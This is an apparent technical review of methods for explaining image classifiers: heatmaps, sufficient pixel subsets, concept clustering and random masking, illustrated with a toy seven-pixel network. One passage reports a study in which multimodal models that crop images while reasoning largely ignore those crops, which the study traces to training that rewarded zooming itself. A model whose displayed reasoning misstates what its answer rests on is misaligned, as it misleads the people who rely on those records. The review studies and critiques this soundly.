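Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between the patches through attention. Integrated gradients and occlusion work on these models unchanged, because they require only gradients or outputs. Grad-CAM has to be adapted, because a transformer has no convolutional feature maps in its final layers. Attention weights can also be used as a heatmap, but they cover only part of the route from input to output. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 to attention maps for an older kind of text network. It also applies to transformers, where direct connections carry information past the attention steps.

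*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the randomisation check on HiT, a transformer designed so that each patch's part in the decision is visible. It randomises the weights from the deepest layers to the shallowest, and the resulting maps differ greatly from the originals, with low rank correlation and somewhat higher Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their order. This shows that the maps depend on the learned weights, but it does not establish the paper's stronger conclusion that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The check also covers only one architecture with its own maps, so it provides little evidence about the older methods when applied to ordinary transformers.

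These tests have not led to a common standard of faithfulness. According to Wan and colleagues, earlier surveys agree that the lack of unified evaluation metrics is a problem. Sarpong and Commey respond with a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind a heatmap.

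## How are important regions chosen and cut out?

A heatmap has no boundary around the important part of an image, so anyone who wants a crop has to choose one. There are three common ways to do this. The first is to keep only the parts of the heatmap above a threshold and draw a box around them. The second is to search directly for a set of pixels that is enough for the network's decision. The third is to search many images for patches that produce a similar response inside the network, and show a few as examples.

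### Boxes drawn from heatmaps

The usual procedure keeps every pixel above a threshold and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all. In the seven-pixel classifier, the pixels of input A contribute (5, 15, 0, 14, 22, 0, 4) to the class score. A threshold of half the maximum, or 11, keeps pixels 2, 4 and 5. The crop runs from pixel 2 to pixel 5, so it also includes pixel 3, which contributes nothing. A threshold of 20 keeps only pixel 5. ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of an image with stored training patches, also thresholds a map to get its boxes.

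Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, judged such boxes in two ways. One was to compare each box with a box that a person had drawn around the object. The box counted as correct if the area the two shared was more than half of the area they covered together. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, with a classifier named GoogLeNet, boxes from gradient heatmaps failed this test for 41.7% of images, and boxes from layer-wise relevance propagation failed for 57.8%. A fixed box in the middle of the picture, covering half its area, failed for 46.3%, because many ImageNet photographs have a large object in the centre. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a box shows what the network used.

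The other way is to give the box to the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal cut it out, stretch it to the size the classifier accepts, and compute

s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the box's share of the image area, p is the probability of the class when the classifier receives only the box, and the logarithm is natural. Lower scores are better. For a box with 20% of the area and a probability of 0.8, the score is log 0.2 − log 0.8 = −1.61 + 0.22, or about −1.39. The whole image with the same probability would score 0.22. If the probability in the 20% box fell to 0.1, the score would be 0.69, which is worse than not cropping at all. Halving the area lowers the score as long as the probability stays above half its previous value. Below 5% of the area, further shrinking gains nothing, a limit that Dabkowski and Gal set to keep the score stable for tiny boxes.

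Their averages for GoogLeNet are all well above −1.39:

| Box | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.37 |
| Fixed box in the centre | 0.65 |
| From the gradient | 0.45 |
| From Dabkowski and Gal's own method | 0.32 |
| Drawn by people around the object | 0.28 |

The logarithm explains the high values, since a single image whose class gets a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum. The average therefore depends heavily on the images that the classifier gets wrong, however good the boxes are.

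*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) objects that the score favours a map of a dog's face over a map of the whole dog, because the face is enough for the classification. It proposes measuring instead the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside a box drawn by a person around the object. This suits someone who wants to find the dog, but favouring the face is correct if the aim is to learn what the classifier needs.

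### Searching for a region that is enough

Dabkowski and Gal distinguish two regions to search for: the smallest that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of seals, the first was a small area around one seal, with part of a face and whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident from this area alone, though even a person would struggle to recognise the animal from it. The second region was much larger, because all the evidence for seals had to be removed.

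Finding either region exactly is impractical. Even a grid of 7 × 7 patches has 2⁴⁹ subsets, or about 563 trillion, so every method uses an approximation. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce a mask in one pass, at more than 100 images per second. They rewarded small, smooth masks that left the class recognisable in the visible part of the image and unrecognisable in the rest. At first the second network ignored the requested class and always masked the dominant object. They corrected this by sometimes requesting a false class during training, for which the best mask was empty. They acknowledge that the second network may have biases of its own.

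An older and more transparent shortcut is to remove pieces of the image one at a time. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did this with a network that recognises 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They divided each picture into segments and repeatedly removed the segment whose loss least reduced the correct scene's score, until the network got the scene wrong. The last version the network still got right was a minimal image.

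In a second version, they used segments that people had drawn around objects, so they could count how often each object remained. The bed remained in 87% of minimal bedroom images, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of minimal art gallery images, and a bookcase in 96% of minimal bookshop images. The network had not been given object labels, so the results suggest that it had learned to use objects as evidence for scenes. The hand-drawn segments bias the test towards this conclusion, because a method that removes whole objects can only find that whole objects matter. But minimal bedroom images also usually contained the region of the bed in the first version, which used automatic segments.

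Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, work with single pixels and look for more than one answer. Their method, Sufficient Input Subsets, uses backward selection:

1. Try masking each visible pixel in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the class probability highest.
2. Repeat until no pixel is visible, keeping a record of the order.
3. Put the pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the probability reaches a chosen threshold. These pixels form a sufficient subset.
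4. Set the subset aside and search the other pixels in the same way. Stop when they no longer reach the threshold together.

Step 2 continues to the end because the probability can fall below the threshold and rise above it again as more pixels disappear. Stopping at the first drop could leave a needlessly large subset.

In the seven-pixel network, the unit's value for input A is 17, with contributions (0, 3, 0, 6, 8, 0, 0). Backward selection first masks pixels 1, 3, 6 and 7, which doesn't change the value, then pixel 2, pixel 4 and finally pixel 5. With a threshold of 13.6, it puts back pixel 5 for a value of 8, then pixel 4 for a value of 14, and stops. The result is the crop from the first table. With a threshold of 8, pixel 5 alone is enough. The search then continues without pixel 5, and pixels 2 and 4 together reach 9, so the same unit and input have two separate sufficient subsets.

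Such a collection can show how inputs combine. The previous section's averaging and multiplying networks had identical heatmaps at the input (1, 1). With a threshold of 0.5, backward selection finds two subsets for the averaging network, one for each input, and a single subset containing both inputs for the multiplying network. More generally, according to Carter and colleagues, a function that takes the largest response among several pattern detectors yields one subset for each pattern under certain conditions, while one that takes the smallest yields a single subset containing all the patterns.

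The method guarantees that removing any single pixel from a subset would push the probability below the threshold. It doesn't guarantee the smallest possible subset, because it tries only one order of removal. It also takes a lot of computation. Finding the first subset requires about 525,000 runs of the network for an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and about 1.26 billion for one of 224 × 224 pixels.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, reduce the computation by dividing the image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and adding patches to a region instead of removing parts of the image. They look for a minimal set of patches that keeps at least 90% of the network's original confidence. Their beam search starts from the patches with the highest values in a heatmap and keeps, for example, 15 candidate regions at a time. At each step it extends every candidate by each of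 the 15 highest-valued patches it does not yet contain, runs the network on the resulting 225 regions, and keeps the 15 that give the highest confidence. It stops when the candidates reach the required confidence.

Shitole and colleagues arrange the results in a structured attention graph. Each sufficient region is at the top, and the branches below it show the region with one more patch removed at each step, along with the remaining confidence. The graph shows which patches cause a large drop in confidence when removed, and in which combinations.

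### How much of an image is enough

Shitole and colleagues found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the area, for 80% of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. When regions were made from the highest-valued patches of Grad-CAM or another heatmap method, ten patches reached the same confidence for only about 50% of the images. A crop made from a heatmap's top patches can therefore be larger than necessary, even if the heatmap ranks patches reasonably well, because those patches may repeat the same evidence.

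Many images also have several sufficient regions. A network recognised a goldfinch with high confidence from any of three different parts of one photograph. How common this is remains uncertain, because two sets of figures in the paper conflict. With the widest search and no shared patches, the average is 1.87 regions per image. But in a breakdown of the same search, 79% of images have only one region and almost none have more than three. That would put the average at about 1.2. By the breakdown, which is more cautious, 18% of images have at least two regions with no patch in common. If regions may share one patch, the figure is at least 31%. For these images, a single crop shows only one of the ways the network can reach its decision.

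When the pieces are single pixels instead of patches, the sufficient sets can be unrecognisable. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels (about 50) were enough for 99% confidence. For ImageNet, they used a faster variant that ranks pixels by gradient and masks many at once, and found that about 9% of the pixels were enough for 90% confidence. The sufficient pixels for a pizza were mainly on the rim of the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

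Four people tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images from the 5% of pixels that backward selection had kept. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the full images. The networks used to select the pixels classified such subsets with 92% to 95% accuracy, about as well as they classified complete images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which means that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in a region that contains nothing meaningful to a person.

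They argue that these dots are real statistical patterns in the data. New networks that they trained only on the 5% subsets were almost as accurate on the subsets of the test images as ordinary networks are on full images, while networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. But the pixels in each test image were chosen to support the original network's prediction, so their positions alone may reveal the class, which makes the comparison less conclusive. Carter and colleagues also found that one network's subsets rarely work for another. One ResNet18 classified a set of subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. A subset is therefore much stronger evidence about a particular trained network than about its architecture or the object in the picture.

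The exact location of the dots also calls for some caution, because it can depend on the search method. On CIFAR-10, one network's sufficient pixels gathered along the bottom edge of the image, and Carter and colleagues traced this to how the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. Their faster variant found different subsets for the same data. Both kinds of subset are sufficient, since the network still makes its prediction from either one alone, but neither shows that the network ignores the rest of the image when it is visible.

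### Sufficient, necessary and complete

A region that is enough for a decision may still be dispensable. In the seven-pixel example with a threshold of 8, pixel 5 is sufficient, but hiding it leaves pixels 2 and 4, which still reach 9. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give separate definitions for these properties:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that yields the original class when all other pixels are masked.
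- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class when all other pixels stay visible.
- A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.

"Minimal" means no smaller part of the set meets the same conditions. In the example, pixels 2 and 5 form a complete explanation because the unit's value is 11 with only those pixels and 6 without them. Pixels 4 and 5 form another. Pixel 5 alone is sufficient but not necessary, so it is not a complete explanation.

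The toy network's weights and pixel values are never negative, so revealing another pixel can't lower the unit's value. Real classifiers lack this property, so a crop slightly larger than a sufficient one may not be sufficient. Kelly and Chockler show this with a photograph that a ResNet50 network labels "ladybug" with 0.46 confidence. A small set of the photograph's pixels was enough for "ladybug", but revealing 20 more (10, according to the figure's caption) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

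Keeping the label is also a weak requirement, because the confidence can still collapse. For a photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.6 on the full image but only 0.04 on the sufficient pixels. Kelly and Chockler therefore allow an extra condition, that the pixels keep a minimum share of the original confidence. They call a complete explanation 1-complete if its confidence exactly matches the original. For the washbasin, the 1-complete explanation covered 82% of the image. A smaller complete set had already reached a confidence of about 0.76, so some of the added pixels lowered it. When they masked the smaller set, the network labelled the rest of the image "toilet seat".

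Across three networks and three data sets, sufficient explanations from the paper's own tool, ReX, averaged about 4% of the image. They averaged about 14% with pixel rankings from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to altered copies of the image. The 1-complete explanations covered 53% with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. About 4% of the image can therefore be enough for a network to give the same label, but reproducing its exact confidence takes more than half of the pixels. These shares aren't directly comparable with the fifth of the area in structured attention graphs, which use whole patches and require 90% of the original confidence.

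Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a set meets any of these definitions is computationally intractable in general, so ReX approximates. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure. ReX divides the image into four parts, masks them in every combination and records which combinations keep the class. It then splits the parts in those combinations further and tests again. After repeating this many times from different random divisions, it ranks the pixels by how much they contribute to keeping the class, and selects them in that order until it has enough to keep the class. Kelly and colleagues add that such regions are less useful for a negative result such as "no tumour", because the scan then has no specific place for a crop to show. For those images they instead look for a small change that would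 make the classifier report a tumour.

### Hidden pixels are not neutral

All the searches that mask pixels run the network on pictures unlike any photograph, with flat areas, hard borders or isolated dots. This unfamiliarity alone can lower a score. Masking can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch that a classifier might take for grass, which would raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. The shape of the mask can also mislead. They made a mask that barely changed how a photograph of a tabby cat looked but stopped the classifier from recognising the cat.

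Their remedy is to blend the image with a replacement picture:

E = X × M + A × (1 − M)

Here X is the image, M is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, and A is the replacement. If A is black, hidden areas turn black. If A is a blurred copy of X, they lose their detail but keep their general colour, which avoids hard borders. But a blurred seashore is still recognisable, so Dabkowski and Gal switched at random between blurred copies and random colours with noise while training their masking network, to keep the network from adapting to one kind of replacement. They also penalised jagged masks.

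In Sufficient Input Subsets, Carter and colleagues replace each hidden pixel with its average value over the data set, because they found that zeros affected predictions more. Shitole and colleagues hide patches with black or a strong blur and round the patches' corners, which the network might otherwise treat as features. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which the visible pixels must keep the same class when the rest of the image is masked in several different ways. Their approach deals most directly with the mask's own effect on the prediction, because if a region keeps its class only when the rest of the image is black, the prediction depends partly on the black pixels.

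Cutting out a rectangle and enlarging it avoids masking. This suits networks trained on random crops, as is now common, but it changes the object's size and often its proportions. A rectangle also can't include evidence from two distant corners without also including everything between them.

### Patches that recur across images

The crops so far each explain one decision about one image. To show what a network uses for a whole class, ACE, the method introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), collects patches from many images. It takes about 50 images of a class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size and records the activations in a later layer. It then clusters segments with similar activations, removes outliers,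 and treats each cluster as a concept.

For each concept, ACE then moves the activations of the class's images slightly in the direction typical of that concept. The concept's score is the fraction of images for which the network's score for the class rises. For police vans, the Inception-V3 network relied on the tyres and the police logo but not on the asphalt. For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

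They also tested whether the patches were enough without their normal arrangement, by placing examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they examined, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. Its classification of those classes seems to depend more on the patches than on their arrangement. In a separate test, 30 people picked the odd one out among six patches with 99% accuracy, so the clusters were at least visually coherent.

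Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, criticise two steps of this method. ACE fills the space around an irregular segment with a constant colour, which can itself influence the activations, and it assigns each segment to a single cluster even if the segment shows several things. CRAFT uses random rectangular crops instead, which need no filling. It then splits the activations of the crops into shared components by non-negative matrix factorisation:

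A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each row of A holds one crop's activations, each column of W is a concept, and the corresponding row of U holds the amount of each concept in the crop. All the numbers are zero or positive. A crop can contain several concepts in different amounts. Suppose a layer has three activations and two concepts, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 5) then contains the first concept in amount 2 and the second in amount 3, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5).

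CRAFT shows what a concept looks like by displaying the crops that contain the most of it. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues interpret the concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a concept is hard to interpret, they take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer, which may separate the concept into simpler ones. CRAFT also produces heatmaps that show where each concept appears in a given image. When a network mistook a photograph of an astronaut on the moon for a shovel, CRAFT attributed the mistake mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". These names are human interpretations of the example crops, and a group of crops with snow, trousers and shovels could suggest several names.

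Sufficient regions from many images can also be combined into a general rule. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) run the beam search on many images of a class, using segments that follow the picture's contours instead of square patches. They label the segments with object parts by matching them to a small set of annotated images, then look for a short list of rules, such as "head, wing and beak", that covers most of the class. The automatic labels were right for about 84% of segments on average. In their rules about the position of parts, they leave out the background as uninformative, although this lowers the share of images that the rules cover. The omission makes these rules easier to read but somewhat less faithful, since classifiers often rely on backgrounds.

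### Crops that models make while reasoning

Some recent multimodal models, which process both images and text, crop images themselves. To answer a question about a large photograph, such a model may call a zoom tool, receive an enlarged crop and continue its written reasoning. The crops appear in the record of that reasoning, and a reader may assume they are the evidence behind the answer.

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that crop images as they reason, use those crops to reach their answers. When they replaced each crop with a region from the wrong part of the image and left the written reasoning as it was, the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, and in some cases rose slightly. Accuracy changed far more when they kept the crops and inserted small errors into the text. They conclude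 that the models largely ignore their crops, and blame training that rewards a model for zooming in without checking whether it zoomed in on the right place.

The experiment more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, because the models still had the full photograph and the unchanged text may already have contained what they had read from the original crop. The crop could therefore have influenced the answer through the text. Liu and colleagues propose rewarding crops that are sufficient (another model can answer the question from the crop alone) and minimal (the crop contains little else). This improved their measures of faithfulness, but even when another model can answer from a crop, the first model may not have used it.

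*See2Think* (2026), a newer test, found more dependence on intermediate images in four multimodal models that create or edit pictures while they reason. Corrupting such a picture may strongly affect the answer even if the correct picture helps little. The size of the effect depended on how well the corruption was done. Tests of these models therefore have to measure the benefit of a correct picture separately from the effect of a corrupted one.

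## Why does a crop not give a distribution of importance over pixels?

A distribution of importance gives each pixel a share of a total. In the seven-pixel network with input A, pixel 5 provides 8/17 (47%) of the unit's value, pixel 4 provides 35% and pixel 2 provides 18%. The crop for the same input contains pixels 4 and 5, but it records only whether each pixel is inside or outside. Many different distributions produce the same crop, so the crop alone is not enough to recover the original distribution.

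### One crop from many heatmaps

For a new input, B = (5, 1, 0, 1.5, 1, 0, 4), the network's weights (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) give contributions of (0, 1, 0, 9, 4, 0, 0), so the unit's value is 14. A crop that keeps 80% of that value must give at least 11.2. Pixel 4 alone gives 9, pixels 2 and 4 give 10, and pixels 4 and 5 give 13, so the crop is pixels 4 and 5, the same as for input A.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
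|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, input A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution, input B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% crop, A and B | hidden | hidden | hidden | shown | shown | hidden | hidden |

In input A, pixel 5 contributes more than pixel 4. In input B, pixel 4 contributes more than twice as much as pixel 5. Both inputs give the same crop, so a procedure that uses only the crop would rank the two pixels the same way for both and be wrong for at least one. More generally, if pixels 4 and 5 provide the whole value between them, the 80% rule yields this crop whenever pixel 4's share is above 20% and below 80%.

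A crop holds much less information than a heatmap. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a heatmap with 256 shades takes up 50,176 bytes before compression. A free-form crop needs one bit per pixel, an eighth of that. A rectangular crop needs only four bytes, because an image of this size contains about 635 million different rectangles.

A reader who knows the rule behind a crop can narrow down the possible distributions of importance. Here the 80% rule implies that pixels 4 and 5 together provide at least 80% of the value and that neither does so alone. But the reader still can't tell which of the two provides more, and can't infer even this much if the caption omits the rule or someone drew the box by eye.

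Dividing a crop's total equally among its pixels gives a distribution, but the shares would be equal whatever the network had computed. This division treats the crop as a heatmap with two levels, 1 inside and 0 outside. For input A, pixels 4 and 5 would get 7 each instead of 6 and 8, and for input B they would get 6.5 each instead of 9 and 4.

Stating the crop's total share adds some information. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes how Lapuschkin and colleagues added up relevance inside and outside the box around an object to measure how much a model relied on the object and how much on its surroundings. For the crop of pixels 4 and 5, the same calculation gives 82% for input A and 93% for input B. The result is a distribution over two regions, so it still doesn't show which of the two pixels contributed more. Calculating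 it also requires the pixels' contributions, which the crop alone doesn't provide.

A rectangular crop can also consist mostly of irrelevant pixels. Suppose a network relies on two patches of 10 × 10 pixels in opposite corners of a 100 × 100 image. The smallest rectangle that contains both is the whole image, 98% of which is irrelevant. Two separate boxes would fix this, but not the case of a diagonal line one pixel wide that runs from corner to corner, because the smallest box around its 100 pixels is also the whole image. A free-form crop can leave out the irrelevant pixels, but it still doesn't show which pixels inside its outline matter more.

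### Pixels outside the crop

Readers may also assume that everything outside a crop was unimportant. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, show the mistake with a simple rule for approving loans. The rule approves an applicant who meets any of these conditions:

- being over 20 and borrowing for education
- having a credit score above 700
- having a bank balance above 50,000

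An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the outcome whatever values the other features take. Tests on image crops are less strict, because they try only one or a few replacements for the hidden pixels. An applicant who meets all three conditions has three abductive explanations: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. If the bank reports only age and purpose, the applicant learns that these two were enough, but cannot tell whether the credit score played any role or mattered more than age. Biradar and colleagues consider the credit score arguably more relevant than age, because it is enough by itself.

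### Two patches with the same heatmap

A heatmap, in turn, can lack information that a tested crop contains, as with the averaging and multiplying networks. The same happens with Shapley values. For example, suppose two classifiers each examine two patches of an image, a and b. One gives a score of 1 if either patch is visible, and the other gives 1 only if both are. In game theory, a coalition is a set of participants. Here, the coalitions are the four possible sets of visible patches.

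| Visible patches | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of a patch is its average effect on the score over all orders in which one could reveal the patches. Two patches have two orders, so with v for the score of a coalition, the value of patch a is

φ(a) = ½ × [v(a) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(a and b) − v(b)]

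If either patch is enough, this gives ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. If both are needed, it gives ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. Patch b gets the same values because the patches are interchangeable, so the two heatmaps are identical. The minimal sufficient sets differ. They are {a} and {b} for the classifier that needs only one patch, and {a, b} for the classifier that needs both.

The same thing happens with more patches. With ten patches, we can build ten classifiers, where the first requires any one patch, the second any two, and so on up to all ten. Each patch has a Shapley value of 1/10 in all ten classifiers, but the classifier that requires any five patches has 252 minimal sufficient sets, while the one that requires all ten has only one. Shapley values can't preserve such differences in general, because they reduce the scores of all coalitions to one number per patch, which for a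 7 × 7 grid means reducing 2⁴⁹ scores to 49 values.

A crop shows the difference between the two classifiers only if someone has tested whether a smaller crop would also be sufficient. For both classifiers, thresholding the heatmap at any level below ½ gives a crop that contains both patches and is sufficient. To tell the classifiers apart, one has to hide one patch and run the classifier again.

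The result also depends on the test used. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that a small sufficient set may omit important features, and proposes searching for a set that is both sufficient and necessary, similar to Kelly and Chockler's complete explanations. For both of our classifiers, only {a, b} meets both conditions. This set includes the patch that {a} or {b} would omit, but it doesn't show whether one patch would have been enough.

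Some heatmaps differ between the two classifiers. Occlusion gives each patch a value of 1 if the classifier needs both patches. If either patch is enough, it gives each a value of 0, because the score stays at 1 when only one is hidden. But this second map is blank, as it would be for a classifier that ignored both patches.

### Weights and subsets have different aims

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) argues that minimal sufficient subsets have a different purpose from additive explanations, whose weights satisfy completeness.

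They demonstrate the difference with text models simple enough to understand exactly. One model scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good". Otherwise it gives 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good", and 0 if none of these appears. For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" is outside the subset but has about three times the weight of "very", which is inside. We therefore can't assume that a minimal crop contains the strongest part of a heatmap.

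Both results are correct for their own purpose. The word "nice" has weight because the model would rely on it if "good" were missing. The subset concerns only the complete review, in which "very good" determines the score. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, calls the weights a neighbourhood explanation and the subset a pointwise explanation.

Sometimes a reader needs both kinds of explanation to understand a prediction. Another of the models adds up its scores for the appearance, smell and taste of a beer. One review praises the appearance and smell but criticises the taste, and the scores for smell and taste cancel exactly. The minimal sufficient subset contains only "amazing" and "appearance", although the model used all three judgements. The Shapley values show that the other words mattered, but they don't make the exact cancellation clear.

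Hiding features can also produce a misleading subset. For example, one model scores only the taste of a beer and links each word of praise to the nearest aspect of the beer that isn't hidden. If we hide the first "amazing" and the word "smell" in the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the model links the second "amazing" to taste. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" then count as a minimal sufficient subset, although the model doesn't combine them in the full review. The Shapley values are more informative here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

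### Rebuilding a map from many crops

A single crop does not show how importance is distributed over pixels, but enough crops can, given a rule for combining them.

One way is to make crops at increasing thresholds. For input A, pixel 5 alone is enough for any threshold up to 47% of the unit's value. Above 47% the crop also needs pixel 4, and above 82% it also needs pixel 2, so the ranking is 5, 4, 2. For input B, pixel 4 is enough up to 64%, pixels 4 and 5 are enough up to 93%, and pixel 2 again comes last. If we also record the value each crop keeps, we can subtract to get the exact contributions. For input A, they are 8 for pixel 5, 14 − 8 = 6 for pixel 4 and 17 − 14 = 3 for pixel 2.

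This works because the network is additive and has no negative contributions. In other networks, the smallest sufficient sets may not fit inside one another. Suppose patch a alone keeps 50% of a score. Patches b and c keep 90% together but nothing separately, and adding only one of them to a changes nothing. The smallest set is {a} at a threshold of 50% and {b, c} at 90%. Patch a is in the smaller crop but not in the larger one, so the crops give no ranking. Removing pixels in order of relevance, a test that Montavon and colleagues call pixel-flipping, always produces nested sets, but the order comes from an existing heatmap.

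Another way is to average over random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this without using anything from inside the network:

1. Make a small grid and set each cell to visible or hidden at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than image size by interpolation, and cut an image-sized mask from it at a random position.
3. Multiply the image by the mask and record the class score.
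4. Repeat this with many masks and average them, with each mask weighted by its score.
5. Divide the result by the average visibility of a pixel.

For N masks, the value of pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ 1/(E[M] × N) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here f is the class score, I is the image, Mᵢ is one mask, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average visibility. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, S(λ) estimates the average score when pixel λ is visible.

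If each pixel in the seven-pixel network is visible half the time, independently of the others, the average score when a pixel is visible is its own contribution plus half the sum of the other pixels' contributions. For input A, this gives 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 for pixel 5, 11.5 for pixel 4, 10 for pixel 2 and 8.5 for the rest. For input B, pixel 4 gets 11.5, pixel 5 gets 9, pixel 2 gets 7.5 and the rest get 7. The averages correctly reverse the order of pixels 4 and 5 between the two inputs, which a single 80% crop can't do. They are on a different scale from the contributions, so pixel 1 gets 8.5 for input A although it has no connection to the unit.

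A single mask would give a picture with only two values, the mask's score where pixels are visible and 0 elsewhere. According to Gaya-Morey and colleagues, the original experiments used 4,000 or 8,000 masks per explanation, depending on the model. When a ResNet50 network detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep, Petsiuk and colleagues used the resulting map to find that it had mistaken the one black sheep for a cow.

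Minimal sufficient sets can also be combined. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) notes that such sets are not intended to provide feature attribution, and defines a feature's importance as the proportion of all minimal sets that contain it. In one example, a model predicts that a person's income is below $50,000, and there are two minimal sets: education with weekly working hours, and education with marital status. Education is in both sets, so it gets 1, while hours and status each get ½. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes these scores as extending the plain sets with additional information. Calculating them takes a lot of computation because it requires every minimal set, so Yu and colleagues also offer an approximation that can stop early.

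The scores depend on the rule for combining the sets. Biradar and colleagues compare three:

| Rule | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets containing the feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same count, with each set weighted by 1/size | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 1/size of the smallest set containing the feature | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |

They prove that each rule is the only one that satisfies a particular list of conditions, so the choice of rule depends on which conditions a user wants. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls the proportion of sets an "unbiased" measure of influence. In the loan example, however, that proportion is one third for every feature, so age and the credit score rank equally, although the credit score is enough by itself and age is not.

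Combining sets into scores can also discard information. A second version of Yu and colleagues' measure divides each set's vote equally among its members. For the two-patch classifiers, it gives both patches ½ whether either patch is enough or both are needed, just as Shapley values do. Even a complete collection of minimal sufficient sets may not distinguish two inputs. At the 80% threshold, inputs A and B both have {4, 5} as their only minimal sufficient set, so any rule that computes scores from these sets alone gives the two inputs the same scores. Distinguishing them requires crops at other thresholds or the values that partial crops keep.

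### Graded masks

Graded masks are between heatmaps and crops, because they dim pixels by different amounts instead of showing or hiding them. RISE uses such masks during its calculation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that enlarging the random grids gives the masks values between 0 and 1. Describing a pixel's value as the average score when that pixel is visible is therefore exact only if one ignores the enlargement.

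A graded mask can also be the final picture. Montavon and colleagues suggest scaling a heatmap to values between 0 and 1 and multiplying the image by it:

P(x) = x ⊙ R(x)

Here x is the image and R(x) is the scaled heatmap. Their product shows the relevant parts of the photograph in their own colours, which helps when a scene is cluttered. Unlike a crop, it is graded, but each pixel's brightness depends on both its relevance and its original value. For input A, dividing the contributions by their maximum of 8 gives relevance values of 0.375 for pixel 2, 0.75 for pixel 4 and 1 for pixel 5. Multiplying these by the pixel values 3, 1 and 2 gives 1.125, 0.75 and 2. Pixel 2 now looks brighter than pixel 4, although it has half the relevance. A viewer with the original image could divide the product by it to recover the scaled relevance, except where the original pixel is black.

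Transparent overlays have a similar problem. Gaya-Morey and colleagues warn that if an overlay marks relevance in green, viewers may not be able to tell it apart from green objects in the scene. They suggest changing the overlay's colour or making the photograph fainter.

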